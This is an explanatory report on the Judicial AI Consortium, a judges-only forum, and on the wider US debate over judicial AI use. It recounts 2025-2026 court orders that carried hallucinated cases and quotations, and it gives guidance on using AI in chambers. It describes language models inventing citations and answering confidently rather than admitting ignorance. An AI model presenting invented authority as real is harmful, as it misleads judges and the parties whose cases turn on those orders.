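# The Judicial AI Consortium and the debate over how US judges should use AI

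## US courts, judges' chambers and the AI errors of 2025

The Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium (JAIC) is a forum on artificial intelligence open only to US judges. Three sitting judges, Maritza Dominguez Braswell, Xavier Rodriguez and Scott Schlegel, launched it in January 2026. Their view is roughly that AI may help with a judge's work as long as the judge makes the decisions. Others want to keep generative AI (software such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text in response to a request) out of judging altogether. Still others want court systems, rather than individual judges, to choose the tools and set the policies. Much of the argument stems from a handful of court orders containing invented cases or quotations, which came to light in 2025 and 2026.

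### State and federal courts

The United States has both state and federal courts. State courts hear the great majority of cases, including most crimes, divorces, evictions and contract disputes. Federal courts hear cases that arise under federal law or the Constitution, and some disputes between citizens of different states. A typical state has trial courts (called superior courts in Georgia and California), an intermediate court of appeals and a supreme court. Many states elect their judges. Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals court judge, told Smith and Sanders (2026) in *AI in the Judiciary*, an episode of their podcast on Texas appeals, that each of his state's five appeal circuits has its own budget, so his court has to find the money for an AI server itself.

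Federal trial courts are organized into 94 districts, with at least one in every state. The president nominates the district judges who preside over these courts, the Senate confirms them, and they hold office for life under Article III of the Constitution. Magistrate judges work in the same courthouses, but the district judges appoint them to renewable eight-year terms. They handle matters that district judges refer to them, such as disputes over evidence-gathering, settlement talks and early criminal hearings, and they can try a whole civil case if both sides agree. Appeals go to one of 13 courts of appeals, where judges usually sit in panels of three and review the written record for legal error instead of hearing witnesses again. JAIC's founders hold different kinds of judgeships: Braswell is a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, Rodriguez a federal district judge in Texas, and Schlegel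 a state appellate judge.

### From filing to signed order

A ruling usually starts with a motion, which is a request for the judge to take some action, such as dismissing the case or blocking a law. Each side files a written argument that cites statutes and earlier cases, often with sworn declarations attached. The papers then go to chambers, the judge's office and personal staff. A law clerk, typically a recent law school graduate, reads them, researches the law and writes either a bench memo (an internal summary for the judge) or a draft opinion. Student interns may help. The judge decides the motion and revises the opinion, someone checks the citations, and the judge signs the order. Staff then enter it on the docket, the official list of everything filed in the case.

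State trial judges often save time by announcing a ruling and telling one of the lawyers to write it up. Schlegel did this as a trial judge, giving the lawyers ten business days to deliver a judgment for him to sign. A made-up case can therefore enter an order through a lawyer's draft, as happened in Georgia and California, or through the judge's own chambers, as happened in two federal courts in 2025.

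### Why generative AI makes things up

Tools like ChatGPT run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It builds an answer fragment by fragment, each time picking a likely continuation, without looking up a register of real cases. Legal citations have a very regular form (two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page and a year), so a model trained on many of them can produce a new one that looks ordinary. A Georgia lawyer's brief in *Shahid v. Esaam* cited "Johnson v. Johnson, 285 Ga. 408 (2009)". The Georgia Court of Appeals could not find that case by name, by citation or by its supposed holding, and suspected AI (Watkins, 2025). Models also tend to guess where a careful person would admit ignorance, partly because training has often rewarded an answer over "I don't know", and the guesses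 are worded as confidently as everything else.

These errors are usually called hallucinations. In court papers, they include nonexistent cases, real cases cited for holdings they do not contain, and quotations that do not appear in their supposed source. A simple database search can expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a quotation from it is false.

Many newer tools search for documents first and then have the model write from what they found. ACEDS's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now* describes Perplexity, a self-styled "answer engine" that features in the Mississippi case below, as working this way. Searching helps, though the model can still misread or blend what it retrieves. Watkins quoted a finding that general-purpose models of the ChatGPT 3.5 generation hallucinated at least 75 percent of the time on questions about a court's core ruling.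 Ho and Martin's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) cites an evaluation, co-written by one of them, that put the rate between 17 and 33 percent for leading AI legal-research products, which do search. Models have improved a great deal since those tests, but when Ho and Martin ran a mock oral argument with a newer model and included a false account of a precedent in a question, the model reasoned as if the account were true.

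### The New Jersey and Mississippi rulings

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*, a securities suit against a biopharmaceutical company. On July 22 the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in the opinion but did not ask him to reconsider the result, according to an extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law professors' blog. They told him that the opinion said motions to dismiss had been denied in three cited cases where judges had granted them, and that it attributed numerous quotations to decisions that do not contain them. It also attributed statements to the defendants that were not in the sources it cited. Grassley (2025), in a letter to Neals, repeated the two examples, one of them a claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". These misquotations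 were especially serious because the suit concerned what the company had told investors.

By then, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, plaintiffs suing another biopharma company had cited the opinion as authority; their lawyers agreed to withdraw the citation once the other side pointed out errors. That case was presumably *Outlook Therapeutics*, a parallel case in the same district that CorMedix's lawyers named in their letter. Neals had the opinion taken off the docket on July 23, with a note that the court had entered it in error, and issued a replacement on August 19 that denied the motion to dismiss.

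The Mississippi order had a more immediate effect on the public. On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a district judge in Jackson, issued a temporary restraining order that paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. In a companion letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) wrote that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the statute, made factual claims without support in the record, and relied on declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. The state's lawyers raised the problem two days later. Wingate removed the original order from public view and replaced it with a corrected version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes as backdated. He refused the state's request to preserve the original and explain the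 mistakes, calling them "clerical" and saying that no further explanation was warranted.

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on October 6. He pointed out to Wingate that a magistrate judge in another case on Wingate's docket had just required a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities had got into a brief. Grassley asked what made Wingate's own errors clerical.

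Both judges replied two weeks later through the director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts, the agency that supports the federal judiciary. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers and the intern's law school already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but the chambers' ban had only been spoken. Neals put it in writing, to apply until the Administrative Office replaced its July 2025 interim guidance with permanent guidance. He also tightened his review of drafts. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Since then, a second law clerk has had to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final draft.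 He explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in legal reasoning or in the judgment.

Both judges gave the same underlying explanation, that an early draft went onto the docket before the usual review. This may well be true, but their letters can't be treated as two independent accounts. They are dated a day apart and share several sentences almost word for word, including the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed". Grassley had asked each judge to describe the human review before release, including the judge's own. Neither said who posted the draft or whether he had read it before it went out under his name.

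Grassley was also wrong to complain that Neals's August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals quoted a footnote from the August opinion saying that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". But the quoted sentence does not mention false quotations or AI, so a reader of the new opinion would not have learned from it what had gone wrong.

An unwritten ban did not prevent the New Jersey error. Both judges noted that the commercial tools their chambers use to check citations contain AI, which is why Neals distinguished drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools that have AI built in. Because such tools are already in use, a rule of "no AI in chambers" is hard to state precisely.

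Grassley accepted the explanations. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, he commended both judges for their honesty and asked the judiciary for permanent policies. He later said in a floor speech that opposing lawyers with time and money had caught the errors in both cases. If the same thing had happened to a poor or self-represented party, he said in the committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, "the truth may never have come to light."

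### The Georgia orders, and one from California

The Georgia case that drew the most attention in 2025 was a divorce that a husband filed in 2022. He notified his wife, who had moved to Texas, by publishing a notice instead of having the papers delivered to her. After the divorce became final, she asked the court to reopen it, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had prepared the order and that the judge signed it in May 2024. On appeal, Lynch ignored the wife's complaint about the fake cases and filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were either fictitious or irrelevant.

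Watkins, writing for the Court of Appeals on June 30, 2025, threw out the order refusing to reopen the divorce, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed. The court made no finding on who or what had put the fake cases into the order. The ABA Journal later overstated the ruling, writing that the court had "overturned a divorce decree". Whether the decree should be overturned was a question for the new hearing.

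On the podcast with Smith and Sanders, released on March 31, 2026, Schlegel described a lawyer-drafted order with hallucinated cases that a judge had signed unchecked. He said that the higher court had just affirmed it because nobody had objected in time. "I think it was in Georgia," he said. It can't have been the order in the divorce case, which was vacated. It can't have been the one in the next Georgia case, a murder conviction, either, because the state's supreme court didn't rule on that until May 2026, and it vacated that order too.

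His description does match a California decision of March 5, 2026, about visitation rights to a dog named Kyra. The State Bar of California's course materials *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprint the opinion. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the dog. His former partner's lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, cited two cases against him, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*. *Twigg* was a made-up case that her client had found in a Reddit article. The *Teegarden* citation was also false, though there is a real case of that name about spousal support. The court commissioner ruled against Torres and told Torres's lawyer to write the order. She included both fake citations, and the commissioner approved the order.

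The appeals court agreed with Torres that relying on fictional cases was an abuse of discretion, but it affirmed the order because his own lawyer had drafted it and never objected. Schlegel named no case, so matching his account to this one is an inference, but the timing and every detail except the state fit. The Georgia murder appeal had its oral argument on March 18, which might explain the mention of Georgia. One speaker on the podcast read too much into the decision, taking it to mean that a hallucinated citation does not affect an order's validity. The longer extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) show that the result depended heavily on who had drafted the order, and the court cited the Georgia divorce ruling with approval.

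The murder case is probably the gravest of these. Hannah Payne, serving life plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft both the state's briefs and the proposed order denying her request, and did not check the citations. The trial court's order of September 12, 2025, contained at least nine citations that were fictitious or did not support the point. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and sent the case back for a new order, with an instruction that neither side's lawyers write it. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, reports that weeks later, in June, the Georgia Court of Appeals found at least one hallucinated case in an order drafted by the plaintiffs' attorney, and called it "regrettable" that the trial court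 had noticed none of the errors.

### When the error is a judge's

Hallucinations appear far more often in lawyers' filings than in judges' orders; Ho and Martin mention a database of more than 1,800 decisions worldwide that discuss alleged or proven hallucinations. Schlegel says the handful from judges matter more because a court can punish a lawyer or strike a filing, whereas a judge's error "becomes the law."

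Taken literally, that is most true of courts like his own, because published appellate opinions generally bind the trial courts below them. A federal district judge's opinion binds no other judge, though lawyers cite such opinions for their persuasive value, and Neals's draft was cited within weeks. A signed order at any level binds the parties. Wingate's order paused a state law, and the Georgia orders left a divorce case closed and denied a prisoner a new trial.

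Undoing an order is also harder than answering a brief. An opponent and a judge can both check a lawyer's citations before the court relies on them. A judge's order takes effect first, and the losing side must then go back to the same judge or pay for an appeal, where the rules favor leaving the order in place. If there is no transcript of the hearing, appeals courts ordinarily presume that the trial court was right. The wife in Georgia had no transcript and overcame that presumption only because the fake cases appeared in the order itself. Torres's argument about the fake cases failed because he raised it too late.

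A judge's signature can also make a false citation look genuine. When the California court demanded a copy of *Twigg*, Bonar admitted that the case did not exist. She said she had assumed that citations in the court's official record "had already been vetted", although she had cited the case herself in a letter to the other side before the court did.

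## How the Judicial AI Consortium began and how it works

The consortium grew out of a newsletter about AI that Braswell wrote for judges only. Readers emailed to thank her after every issue, but she told Sherman in *Judicial AI Consortium Aims to Set the Record Straight* that a newsletter is "just one judge's perspective". She wanted to learn from other judges as well as inform them.

Braswell looked at the existing groups where judges could discuss AI. The Sedona Conference, a research institute where judges, lawyers and academics work on problems in litigation, has such groups, and so does the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national lawyers' organization. Most of these groups mix judges with practicing lawyers, and the programs for judges alone did not focus on AI. In Justin Smith's *The New Legal Skill Set*, an interview for the litigation-software company Everlaw, Braswell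 said that judges hold back in mixed groups because someone might take a remark out of context and treat it as a sign of how they lean. For example, a judge might wonder aloud whether AI summaries of evidence are reliable, and a lawyer in the room might argue that question before her a month later.

So Braswell called Rodriguez and Schlegel; she and Schlegel had spoken on panels about AI. The two men had already worked together on *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for judges and their chambers written by five judges and a professor. By her account, the three started the new group within a couple of weeks. Schlegel announced it on January 23, 2026, and Law360 described it as an educational forum in *Judges In Colo., La. And Texas Launch Judge-Only AI Forum*.

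JAIC launched three months after the New Jersey and Mississippi judges explained their withdrawn rulings to Grassley, but the founders' accounts only partly support the idea that it was a response to the errors in those rulings. Schlegel told Smith and Sanders that "we don't want to be those two federal judges", but he was explaining why chambers need an AI policy. When Braswell told Justin Smith how the group began, she talked about her newsletter and the lack of a place only for judges, and did not mention the two rulings. Elsewhere in the interview, she said that hallucinations were "just scratching the surface" of what worries her.

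### The three founders

Braswell came to the bench from private practice and state government. More than a decade ago she co-founded a small law firm that competed with much larger ones for disputes over mortgage-backed securities. These disputes involved enormous numbers of loan files, so her firm and a technology company built databases and decision trees to help review them, which she says cut the work from years to months. The firm also looked at AI research tools around 2015 and decided they weren't good enough yet. She later led one of the largest divisions of the Colorado Attorney General's Office, according to Thomson Reuters' *The Hon. Maritza Dominguez Braswell*.

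She is a federal magistrate judge who co-chairs the District of Colorado's AI committee and teaches a course at the University of Denver on rethinking how courts deliver justice. One of her first projects on the bench was to simplify practice standards, because lawyers kept telling her they had too many to keep track of. She had an intern collect them all, and a few months later she and her colleagues adopted a single set.

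Schlegel sits on Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court just outside New Orleans. It is easy to confuse with the more powerful US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, a federal court in New Orleans that hears appeals from federal trial courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, including Rodriguez's. Smith and Sanders opened their podcast by pointing out the confusion, but their show notes link to the federal court.

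He worked as a financial advisor while attending law school at night, then defended product-liability suits, then spent about five years as a prosecutor. He told Smith and Sanders that the inefficiency of the courtroom "literally drove me crazy," and he ran for judge. After winning a trial judgeship in 2013, he replaced the paper book used to schedule hearings with an online calendar, which cost $150 a year and let lawyers choose their own dates. He also let criminal defendants choose what time to appear and sent them reminders by text. He says fewer people missed court as a result, but he gave no figures. He moved to the appeals court about three years ago. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that he also chaired the Louisiana Supreme Court's AI task force and is on the advisory council of the ABA's AI task force.

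Rodriguez has been a federal district judge in San Antonio since 2003, after serving briefly on the Texas Supreme Court. In Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, he described federal courts as "kind of siloed" and said he was working toward a generative AI tool for his own court, the Western District of Texas, that other federal courts might one day adopt. This project is separate from the consortium.

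None of the consortium's three leaders is an AI skeptic, and all have chosen to allow generative AI in their chambers. In *Judges On AI* (2026), published five days after the launch, Braswell wrote that AI had become "integral to my work". A judge who wants no generative AI in chambers can still join. Schlegel acknowledges that a court's AI policy can be as simple as a ban, though he hopes members won't choose one.

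### Meetings, pop-ins and the questions judges bring

State and federal judges can sign up at aiforjudges.com, which also has a few articles, and then get invitations by email. Judges from other countries have asked to join, but Schlegel said in March that the founders were limiting the group to the US for now.

The consortium holds a large open meeting roughly once a quarter. Between these it runs what the founders call pop-ins, which are 30- to 45-minute conversations for whoever is free. Braswell wants 10 to 20 judges at each. One judge leads the discussion, nobody has to prepare, and members can just listen. The three founders, who make up JAIC's Executive Council, led the first three pop-ins. Braswell said that Samuel Thumma, an Arizona appeals judge who had worked on the 2025 guidelines with Schlegel and Rodriguez, would lead the next one in May. Pemberton (2026) reports in *Insights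 from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* that Thumma has since retired from the bench and now directs the Arizona Supreme Court's Center for Forensics and Artificial Intelligence.

The founders record nothing and keep vendors out. Braswell expects "much more candid dialogue" with only judges in the room, according to ABA Journal's *New group focuses on judges' use of artificial intelligence*. But outsiders therefore can't check what members tell one another.

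Rodriguez's phrase "free from vendors" is best read as a description of who attends the meetings, because the founders do have contact with vendors elsewhere. Braswell writes for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and sells an AI assistant for lawyers called CoCounsel. All three founders discussed the group on that company's podcast in March (Thomson Reuters Institute, *How a new judicial consortium plans to address the impact of AI*, 2026), and Braswell gave her fullest account of JAIC to another vendor, Everlaw. Judges who speak about technology often appear on companies' platforms, and there is no sign that any company has influenced the meetings.

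Schlegel says the idea is that judges can "ask stupid questions". They might ask:

- which tools other judges use, and with what settings;
- whether a tool is actually helpful, and whether a particular use goes too far;
- how to use AI for drafting or for administrative orders;
- whether it could help people who can't afford a lawyer;
- what rules other states and courts have adopted;
- whether a court has an AI policy and, if it doesn't, why not.

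His own court already has an answer to the last of these. Staff there may use approved products for certain tasks and must tell their judge when they do. Braswell says the purpose is to have judges start from knowledge, because they tend to approach AI "from a place of fear", as she told Axios in *May (A)I approach the bench?* in July.

Some items on Schlegel's list were still plans when he gave it. The group had met only twice, and he called the list a "game plan" for discussing AI issues as they reached the courts. When one of the podcast's hosts said he assumed that members had discussed standing orders on AI, or soon would, Schlegel gave only his own opinion of such orders. Without recordings or minutes, it is hard to know which questions take up most of the time, or whether members come to agree on any of them.

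Schlegel calls the group "just a conversation for judges", and neither he nor Braswell has described a course or curriculum. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) describes the group as offering judicial AI training, but "training" is probably too strong a word.

### How many judges take part

More than 100 judges from across the country attended the first meeting, on February 25, 2026. About 20 came to the first pop-in, in March, which Schlegel thought was "a perfect number". By the end of March, more than 200 had signed up, after what Schlegel described as a couple of emails. Braswell told Justin Smith in an undated interview that the figure was about 300. She referred to May as the following month or so, which suggests they spoke in April.

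Rodriguez gave Law360 two membership figures around the start of summer. An article dated June 1 reports about 350 members. An undated article on how three courts are adopting AI, which seems to have come out slightly later, reports 325 "at last count". Members may have left in between, but more likely one number was rounded and the other was a few weeks old. The highest count, "more than 400 judges", is in Braswell's undated Thomson Reuters biography, which probably comes from the second half of 2026.

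The United States has roughly 30,000 state judges and about 2,000 federal ones, depending on how semi-retired judges are counted. Four hundred members would be a little over 1 percent of the total. None of the membership counts separates state judges from federal ones. If nearly all the members were federal, the consortium would have signed up about a fifth of federal judges in its first year, but if nearly all were state judges, it would have signed up just over 1 percent of state judges.

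Signing up is also much easier than attending. The founders have given attendance figures only for the first meeting and the first pop-in. Braswell planned two or three pop-ins a month, which at 10 to 20 judges each would have room for 20 to 60 judges a month, some of them presumably regulars. A better measure of commitment may be the size of what she calls the Contributor group, the members who have offered to help run the consortium. It had about 40 judges in the spring, more than one in eight of those who had signed up by then.

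Judges join the JAIC because they are interested in AI, so however many active members it has, a poll of them would be a poor guide to what American judges think in general.

### What it has produced, and what it cannot do

So far the consortium has mostly held discussions, and it has not published guidelines or a model policy under its own name. In the spring, Braswell said the founders were considering a resource bank, which might hold JAIC's own material as well as a wider collection, but that it depended on what the Contributor group wanted to do.

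This makes it easy to credit JAIC with work its founders did separately. Schlegel's framework for using AI in a judge's work, *AI in Chambers*, is his own, and he invites readers to share it, criticize it or ignore it. Braswell was writing for herself when she proposed, in her August 2026 essay *Invisible Judgments*, that AI tools should interrupt judges at certain points and prompt them to examine their own assumptions. The guidelines that Schlegel and Rodriguez helped write in 2025 came from an ABA working group almost a year before JAIC existed, but represented only the views of the six people who wrote them.

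Public accounts of the group mention no budget, sponsor, membership fee or paid staff. It may not need much money, since a simple website, a mailing list and some volunteers would be enough for its known activities. It needs judges' time more. Three people with full caseloads started it and led all the early sessions, and Schlegel described one of them, Rodriguez, as at the end of his judicial career. The group's future could depend more on whether the Contributors take over some of the work than on another hundred sign-ups.

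The consortium has no authority over any court. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, and Rodriguez says they have "basically 94 independent IT departments." A federal judge who hears about a promising tool at a pop-in still has to follow her own court's rules on using it. State judges answer to their own court systems. In 2025, for instance, California's Judicial Council told the state's 58 superior courts to write policies on generative AI. JAIC also cannot discipline a judge whose order cites an invented case. Complaints about state judges go to state conduct commissions, and complaints about federal judges go to the chief judge and judicial council of their circuit.

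The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a different kind of body, its new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, on November 24. The court appoints all 18 members, gives them administrative support, and requires them to report regularly with recommendations on safeguards, training and oversight. The members include practicing lawyers and two employees of legal-technology companies. Even this committee only advises, but the court can turn its recommendations into rules.

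One of its members is Nichole Patton, a judge in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Earlier in the year she had told Law360 that judges there had not yet had "the opportunity to have the discussion about AI", and that she did not know whether any of them were using it. JAIC could have given her colleagues that discussion, but it could not have authorized them to use an AI tool.

Officials with the authority to write rules don't always succeed in doing so. In *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, Law360 reported that federal officials were slowly moving toward shelving a prominent attempt to write AI rules. But judges have a lot of freedom in how they run their own chambers, and a judge who hears a sensible policy from a colleague at a pop-in can often adopt it without asking anyone. This is the most plausible way for the consortium, which has no power over courts,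 to change what they do. There is no public evidence yet of how often judges adopt policies this way.

### Other AI groups for courts

Rodriguez told Law360 that judges have to ask one another because "no one's providing us any guidance". Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, since the Administrative Office had issued interim guidance to federal courts in July 2025, and Rodriguez himself took, and recommends, a free course from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports state court systems. He is more convincing in his narrower complaint that courts have been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms and training judges to use them.

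JAIC could be confused with two older NCSC groups. One is the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, which NCSC runs with the Thomson Reuters Institute, an arm of the company that sells Westlaw and CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters (2024) announced it in June 2024 as a way to inform and educate the judiciary. The other is the Court AI Implementers' Forum, which NCSC's *Court AI Implementers’ Forum* describes as a community for people developing or installing AI systems in courts.

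| | JAIC | AI Policy Consortium | Court AI Implementers' Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | January 2026 | June 2024 | 2023 |
| Members | US judges only; more than 400 sign-ups | Judges, court administrators, academics and lawyers | More than 120 people, including court technology staff, managers, lawyers and data specialists |
| Funding | No funder announced | Joint project of NCSC and the Thomson Reuters Institute; amounts not announced | Launched by NCSC and two court-technology bodies; no separate funding announced |
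| Output | Unrecorded discussions; resource bank only an idea as of spring 2026 | Monthly webinars, guidance, policy papers, training materials and courtroom reference cards | Monthly online meetings with a presentation of a working AI system |

The AI Policy Consortium works much more in public. It holds a monthly webinar, according to NCSC, and keeps a library of recordings available on demand. It also takes the opposite approach to vendors by partnering with one, Thomson Reuters, which helps run the group through its institute and publicized the webinar series in August 2024. A company that sells AI to courts may have useful expertise, but it also has an interest in courts buying AI, and a judge might reasonably want to hear from someone without that interest.

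The Implementers' Forum is organized more like JAIC, with members who meet regularly and share their experience. Members must work for a court or a related public or nonprofit body, or belong to one of the two technology groups. The Forum considers academics and industry experts case by case. Members agree to contribute to discussions and report on their projects, whereas a judge at a JAIC pop-in can stay silent.

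A judge can use all three groups. For help with a recording that might be a deepfake, the best place to start is the AI Policy Consortium, which updated its guidance on AI-generated evidence in September 2026 and has reference cards for judges to use with it. If her court is about to install an AI system, someone in the Implementers' Forum may have already installed one. JAIC is more useful for questions she would rather not ask in front of lawyers or her court's managers, such as whether other judges let their clerks draft with Claude.

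## The founders' view: AI may assist, the judge decides

The consortium's three founders have each written and spoken a great deal about how judges should use AI, and they agree on most of it. Their argument is roughly this:

- Much of a judge's work is preparation, such as finding exhibits, building timelines and summarizing testimony, and AI can do it much faster than people can.
- AI tools go wrong in ways that are hard to spot without experience, so judges need to have used them.
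- A judge answers for everything that goes out under her name and cannot pass that responsibility to a clerk or a machine.
- So judges may use AI to prepare, with safeguards, as long as they make the decisions themselves.

Braswell adds that people will use AI whatever the judge thinks of it. In her January 2026 article, she wrote that "shadow users" had brought generative AI into workplaces long before their employers had policies, so she considers a ban riskier than permission with limits. Rodriguez (2025) points out in *Judging AI* that the faults people blame on AI existed before it. He writes that lawyers cited nonexistent cases before ChatGPT and that a lazy judge can copy the winning side's brief without AI.

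The founders differ in how hard they push their colleagues to use AI. When Schlegel released his framework for using AI in chambers, he wrote that for many judges "waiting may be the right choice". Braswell thinks avoiding AI would only leave her less prepared for the AI that reaches her courtroom anyway.

Judges can learn how AI fails without using it in live cases, so the founders' point about experience doesn't by itself justify using it there. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told the ABA Journal that she and her clerks gave ChatGPT and Claude a public complaint and a motion to dismiss it, then asked them to write the brief a litigant might file in response. Rodriguez tested AI drafting on a ruling he had already published. Braswell uses ChatGPT to plan trips and family menus, partly to see where it goes wrong. The argument for using AI in live cases depends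 on how much time it saves and whether a judge who uses it stays in charge.

### The guidelines of February 2025

Rodriguez and Schlegel put the core of this view in writing in February 2025, in the guidelines they wrote with Goddard and three others. Schlegel calls them the Sedona Conference guidelines, after their publisher. Dixon and colleagues start from the principle that "judicial authority is vested solely in judicial officers, not in AI systems". They then list 14 things judges may use AI for:

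- in reading and research: legal research, if the tool's training covered a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities; searching and summarizing depositions, exhibits and briefs; making timelines; and checking whether the parties have misstated the law or left out relevant authority
- in writing: routine administrative orders, standard court notices, and the editing and proofreading of draft opinions
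- in communication: unofficial live transcripts, unofficial translations of foreign-language documents, and services that make courts more accessible, including help for self-represented litigants
- in running the court: scheduling, workload studies, analysis of operational data, and organizing documents

They don't claim that the list is complete. But it covers only polishing opinions, not writing them, and nothing on it involves recommending an outcome. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026) describes a newer guide with 19 uses, including converting handwriting to text.

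Dixon and colleagues give more space to warnings than to permissions. They tell judges to read each product's terms of service and to keep confidential material out of a tool unless they are reasonably confident it will stay private. They urge great caution with any tool that helps decide pretrial release or what happens after a conviction. The same prompt can produce different answers on different days. They say a person must verify every output, because as of February 2025 they knew of no tool that had fully solved the hallucination problem. They also warn that a judge may accept an answer because a machine produced it (automation bias) or because it matches what the judge already believed (confirmation bias).

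Another warning is specific to courts. Judges should decide cases on what the parties have put before them, but an AI tool might give the judge a fact from its training data, such as how a phone records its location, that neither side had seen or had a chance to rebut.

### Ten phases and an invented case

Schlegel's *AI in Chambers* (version 1.1, September 2025) turns these principles into a routine. He wrote it mainly for appeals, and for judges who may have only a $20-a-month subscription. The guide advises these judges to switch off the setting that lets the company train on their chats, never share a link to a chat, and never upload sealed filings to a public platform.

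To see how the routine works, take an invented case. A shopper slips on a puddle in a supermarket and sues. She has to show that the store knew about the puddle or should have known. The store asks the trial judge for summary judgment, a ruling that would end the case without a trial, and the judge refuses. The store then files a writ application, which asks the appeals court to step in before trial. It says that an employee inspected the aisle ten minutes before the fall and saw nothing. The shopper attaches a deposition to her opposition, in which another customer testifies that she told a cashier about the puddle half an hour before the fall. Schlegel would take the application through these phases:

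1. Initial human review. The judge reads the filings and the record without AI, does some legal research, works out roughly where the case is heading and decides whether to use AI on it at all. She notices the other customer's testimony.
2. Neutral bench memo. The tool summarizes the arguments, the history of the case and the facts, and sorts the facts into disputed and undisputed. The judge's prompts forbid legal conclusions. Suppose the memo leaves out the other customer and lists the clean inspection as undisputed. The judge has read the deposition, so she should catch this at once.
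3. AI alignment test. This is Schlegel's name for questioning the tool to see whether it has grasped the case. The judge asks for the strongest argument supporting the trial judge, then for the best counterargument, then for the facts that one side stresses and the other ignores. The last of these should bring up the other customer. If the deposition was a scan that the tool couldn't read, no amount of questioning will.
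4. Error check. Staff look for statements that the record does not support, and they keep a note of what the tool got wrong. Here it overlooked testimony attached to an opposition.
5. First drafting pass. By now the court has decided to deny the application, because a jury should settle how long the puddle was there. The judge gives the tool that outcome and her reasons, and it drafts a short ruling.
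6. Iteration and tone. The judge adds legal authority and supplies earlier rulings as models of style, and the tool revises the draft to match. In doing so it adds a quotation to a real precedent that doesn't contain it.
7. Final AI review. The tool goes over the draft for doubtful citations, overstatement, missed jurisdictional requirements and the wrong standard of review. It may flag the quotation, though a tool that invented a quotation may also approve it.
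8. Cite check by people. Staff run the draft through Westlaw or Lexis, which confirms that the precedent exists. Someone then has to open it and look for the quotation. After this, the error goes out with the ruling.
9. Monthly review. Chambers compares its AI-assisted rulings with ordinary ones and asks whether the tool saved any drafting time.
10. Prompt library. Staff keep the prompts that worked in a shared document, with notes, so that new clerks can use them. Schlegel treats this phase as optional.

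Schlegel's process has no phase for making the decision. It goes from recording errors straight to drafting "in the direction the court has chosen". By then the judge has read an AI memo and the tool's best arguments for both sides. She may have decided in the first phase, where Schlegel asks her to clarify the intended direction, but he doesn't ask her to write down her view before she sees the tool's work. Doing so would take a few minutes and let her check later whether the tool had changed her view.

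Ten phases are also a lot for a one-paragraph ruling. Schlegel told The Geek in Review, a legal technology podcast, that practiced users would probably need only three, but he didn't say which. In the supermarket case, the errors are found when the judge reads the file herself and when a person opens the precedent. A shorter process that dropped either check would lose most of the protection. Schlegel seems to agree, at least about the reading. *Augmenting justice* (Butler, 2025) quotes him as saying that the first step is the most important one, "and that is to do your job."

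### Rodriguez's chronologies and his voting-rights test

Rodriguez's everyday use of AI is fairly modest. Before a hearing, he feeds the filings into a tool that produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). Rodriguez says the timeline alone would take his law clerks half an hour to an hour. He might also ask the tool for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. In an age-discrimination case where the employer sought summary judgment, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to find statements that appear discriminatory.

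Rodriguez's most ambitious test came out of a trial over S.B. 1, a 2021 Texas election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Merlin, a company whose software helps lawyers search large collections of documents, agreed to help. The court's IT department vetted the company, and Rodriguez's chambers uploaded about a thousand documents. Search was useful even before the AI generated any text, because the federal courts' own filing system can't search many scanned documents.

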